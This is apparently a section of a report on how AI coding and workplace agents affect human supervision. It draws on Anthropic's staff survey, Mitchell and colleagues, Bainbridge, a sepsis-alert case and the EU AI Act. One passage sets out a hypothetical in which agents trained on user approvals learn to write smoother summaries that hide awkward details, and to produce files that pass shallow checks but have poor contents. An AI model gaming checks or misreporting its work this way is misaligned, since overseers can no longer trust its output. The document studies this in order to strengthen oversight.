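For *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them. Respondents estimated that they used Claude in 59% of their daily work, up from 28% a year earlier. Usage records suggest that they were less involved in each task. Between February and August, the average length of the longest unbroken run of tool calls in a session rose from 9.8 to 21.2, while the average number of human turns fell from 6.2 to 4.1.

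Some engineers worried about a "paradox of supervision", in which using Claude well requires the same coding skills that heavy use may erode. One engineer said that when they debugged by hand, they came to understand the system by reading a lot of code that turned out to be irrelevant to the problem, whereas Claude now takes them straight to it. A security engineer recalled a proposal from Claude that was "really smart in the dangerous way", like an idea from a talented junior engineer, and that only someone with experience would have recognised as dangerous.

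Others disagreed. One said that exploring ideas faster had helped them learn, and another admitted to losing skills but thought they could regain them if necessary. A third doubted that programming would ever go back to how it was, in which case the lost skills might not matter.

The study recorded what people believe about their own skills but did not test those skills. The answers were not anonymous, the respondents worked for the company that makes Claude, and people with strong opinions may have been more likely to take part. Their worry about losing skills is plausible and their examples are useful, but they do not add to the measured evidence that skills decline.

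### How weak oversight could reinforce itself

Mitchell and colleagues go further than Bainbridge, arguing that current agents wear down the abilities that supervision requires and that training could then make the agents harder to supervise. For example, a tired user approves a plan because its summary sounds confident. The developer records the approval as a success, and training on such records favours more plans of that kind. Later versions produce smoother summaries that leave out more of the awkward details, so the next user has even less reason to look closely. This can happen without anyone intending it, whenever a developer wants users to approve plans carefully but measures only whether they approve.

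An agent trained on users' reactions might also learn which failures they tend to notice. If users check whether a file exists but rarely open it, the agent could learn to produce a file with the right name and poor contents.

A clinic that never retrains its model could still have a milder version of the loop. If its memory system treats an uncorrected draft as a good one, every draft the specialist sends without reading reinforces the agent's existing habits.

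Mitchell and colleagues present the training loop as a possibility and don't test it. Each step is plausible, and earlier evidence on approval fatigue and reviewing shortcuts supports the first. The claim that using AI damages thinking has weaker support. One of the studies they cite measured brain activity in people writing essays, but Margondai and colleagues note that it had only 54 participants and that a published comment identified problems with its analysis.

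### Whether the lost skills still matter

Critics of this argument can reply that people lose some skills and gain others whenever tools improve. Few programmers now manage a computer's memory by hand, and software still works. Margondai and colleagues point to two reviews, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, in which calculators improved students' mathematical skills. Anthropic staff estimated that 27% of the work they did with Claude would not have happened without it, and some used it for work outside their own field.

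Mitchell and colleagues consider a similar objection, that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise. The gains at Anthropic don't fully resolve the worry either, because an engineer who can suddenly build interfaces may not be able to tell whether they are sound.

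A stronger reply is that automated checks could take over much of the supervision. In Anthropic's test with planted commands, the automated check stopped far more of them than people did, so an organisation would lose little if its staff became worse at stopping such commands. But someone still has to find out whether the check works, a problem Bainbridge raised about alarms.

Sánchez's review includes a case where a program's failures went unnoticed for some time. Hundreds of US hospitals used the program to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had independently evaluated it. When researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, they found that it had missed two thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Even skilled doctors couldn't have worked out these rates, because they saw one patient at a time. The researchers found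 them by systematically comparing the program's output with what had happened to the patients.

The case partly supports both sides. Making doctors more alert would not have solved the problem, so an organisation may need fewer people watching individual decisions and more systematic testing. But the testing depends on people who can recognise a real case of sepsis, or a sound insurance request, without the machine's help. An organisation might need fewer of these people, but it would still have to train them somehow.

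### Ways to keep supervisors in practice

Mitchell and colleagues draw on research into automation and human-computer interaction to list many possible measures, but they don't test them on people supervising agents.

An organisation can plant known errors in an agent's work to see whether reviewers catch them. Anthropic's experiment shows that this can expose poor attention, but it doesn't show that routine use makes people more attentive. A small organisation would also learn little about any one reviewer. If the clinic planted ten faulty drafts in a month and the specialist caught six, the specialist's true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 26% to 88%. Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a machine's failure rate, because operators would stop trusting the machine. Telling staff that errors will be planted, and revealing each one straight after the review, might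 reduce this problem. The clinic would also have to make sure no planted draft reached the insurer.

Staff could take breaks or rotate between supervising and other work. Refusals dropped late in Anthropic's test sessions, which is a reason to try this. The test didn't include breaks, though, so it can't show how much they would help.

Bainbridge suggested that operators regularly work without the machine, running the plant by hand for a short period in each shift or, failing that, practising on a simulator. Some of Anthropic's engineers already do something similar by occasionally solving a problem without Claude. But in the Polish study, doctors did 47% of their colonoscopies without AI after its introduction, and their detection rate without it still fell. If AI caused the fall, unaided work alone didn't prevent it. Feedback may be the missing part, since Bainbridge argued that this kind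 of knowledge develops only when people use it and see the results. The specialist could draft two requests a week by hand, compare them with the agent's versions and follow both to the insurer's decision.

Asking reviewers to record their own judgement before they see the agent's answer addresses automation bias more directly. It also duplicates some of the work, and Mitchell and colleagues mention early evidence that people dislike designs that reduce over-reliance. The clinic could limit this step to a sample of requests or to the most expensive treatments.

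The reviewer should also not gain from approval. A manager with a target for submitted requests has a reason to overlook a weak one. Mitchell and colleagues recommend separating these roles, but this can conflict with their advice to choose reviewers who know the work. In a small clinic, the only person who understands the insurer may also have the target. Removing the target may then be easier than finding another reviewer.

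Several of these measures involve monitoring staff. Mitchell and colleagues suggest tracking how long reviews take and how often reviewers disagree with the agent, but warn that managers could use the records to judge performance. Staff who know this may keep drafts open longer without reading them, or reject a few good ones to look careful.

### Experts' time and incentives

Careful supervision also takes time. Spending ten minutes on each of 30 requests a week takes the specialist five hours, not counting time spent explaining corrections or reviewing old rules. If a clinic judges the specialist only by the number of requests sent, those hours will look wasted. Mitchell and colleagues recommend dropping targets that discourage scrutiny and rewarding good oversight instead.

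The job can also become less attractive. Bainbridge called monitoring work "very boring but very responsible", with no chance to build the skills the responsibility requires. In one automated plant, managers had to be present on the night shift, or the operators switched to manual control. Bainbridge connected this with how much skill matters to the people who have it, including their confidence that they could take over if necessary.

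Experts have another reason to be reluctant when their corrections teach the agent to do their job. The specialist is hard to replace partly because of ten years of experience with this insurer, and a good set of rules would make that experience available to everyone. One employee Anthropic interviewed felt that their daily work was helping to make their own job unnecessary. Others expected to move on to managing agents or to more specialised reviewing.

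Those interviews were with people who use Claude for their own work, not experts whose employer has asked them to write down what they know. They show that the fear exists, even at a company that benefits from AI, but not that it leads anyone to hold knowledge back. If a specialist did hold back, the clinic might not notice, because corrections would also stop if the agent had no mistakes left to correct. The clinic could reduce the risk by counting sharing knowledge as part of the job and by agreeing beforehand what the specialist will do once the agent needs less help.

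### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act makes some of this a legal duty, but only for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants. An agent doesn't fall into this class just because it acts on its own, so many coding agents are outside it.

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. In Mitchell and colleagues' summary, overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, interpret the output, and override it or intervene, and they must stay alert to automation bias. Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

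The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for most of these duties. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest for the high-risk uses the Act lists, and until August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Deployers therefore need to check which timetable applies to their system.

Neither article sets a minimum share of errors that an overseer must catch. A training certificate may show that someone was competent when they started, but the physicians in Sánchez's review had completed 20 hours of training and still followed wrong advice. A deployer that wants to know whether its overseers are still competent would have to test them on work where it already knows the right answer.
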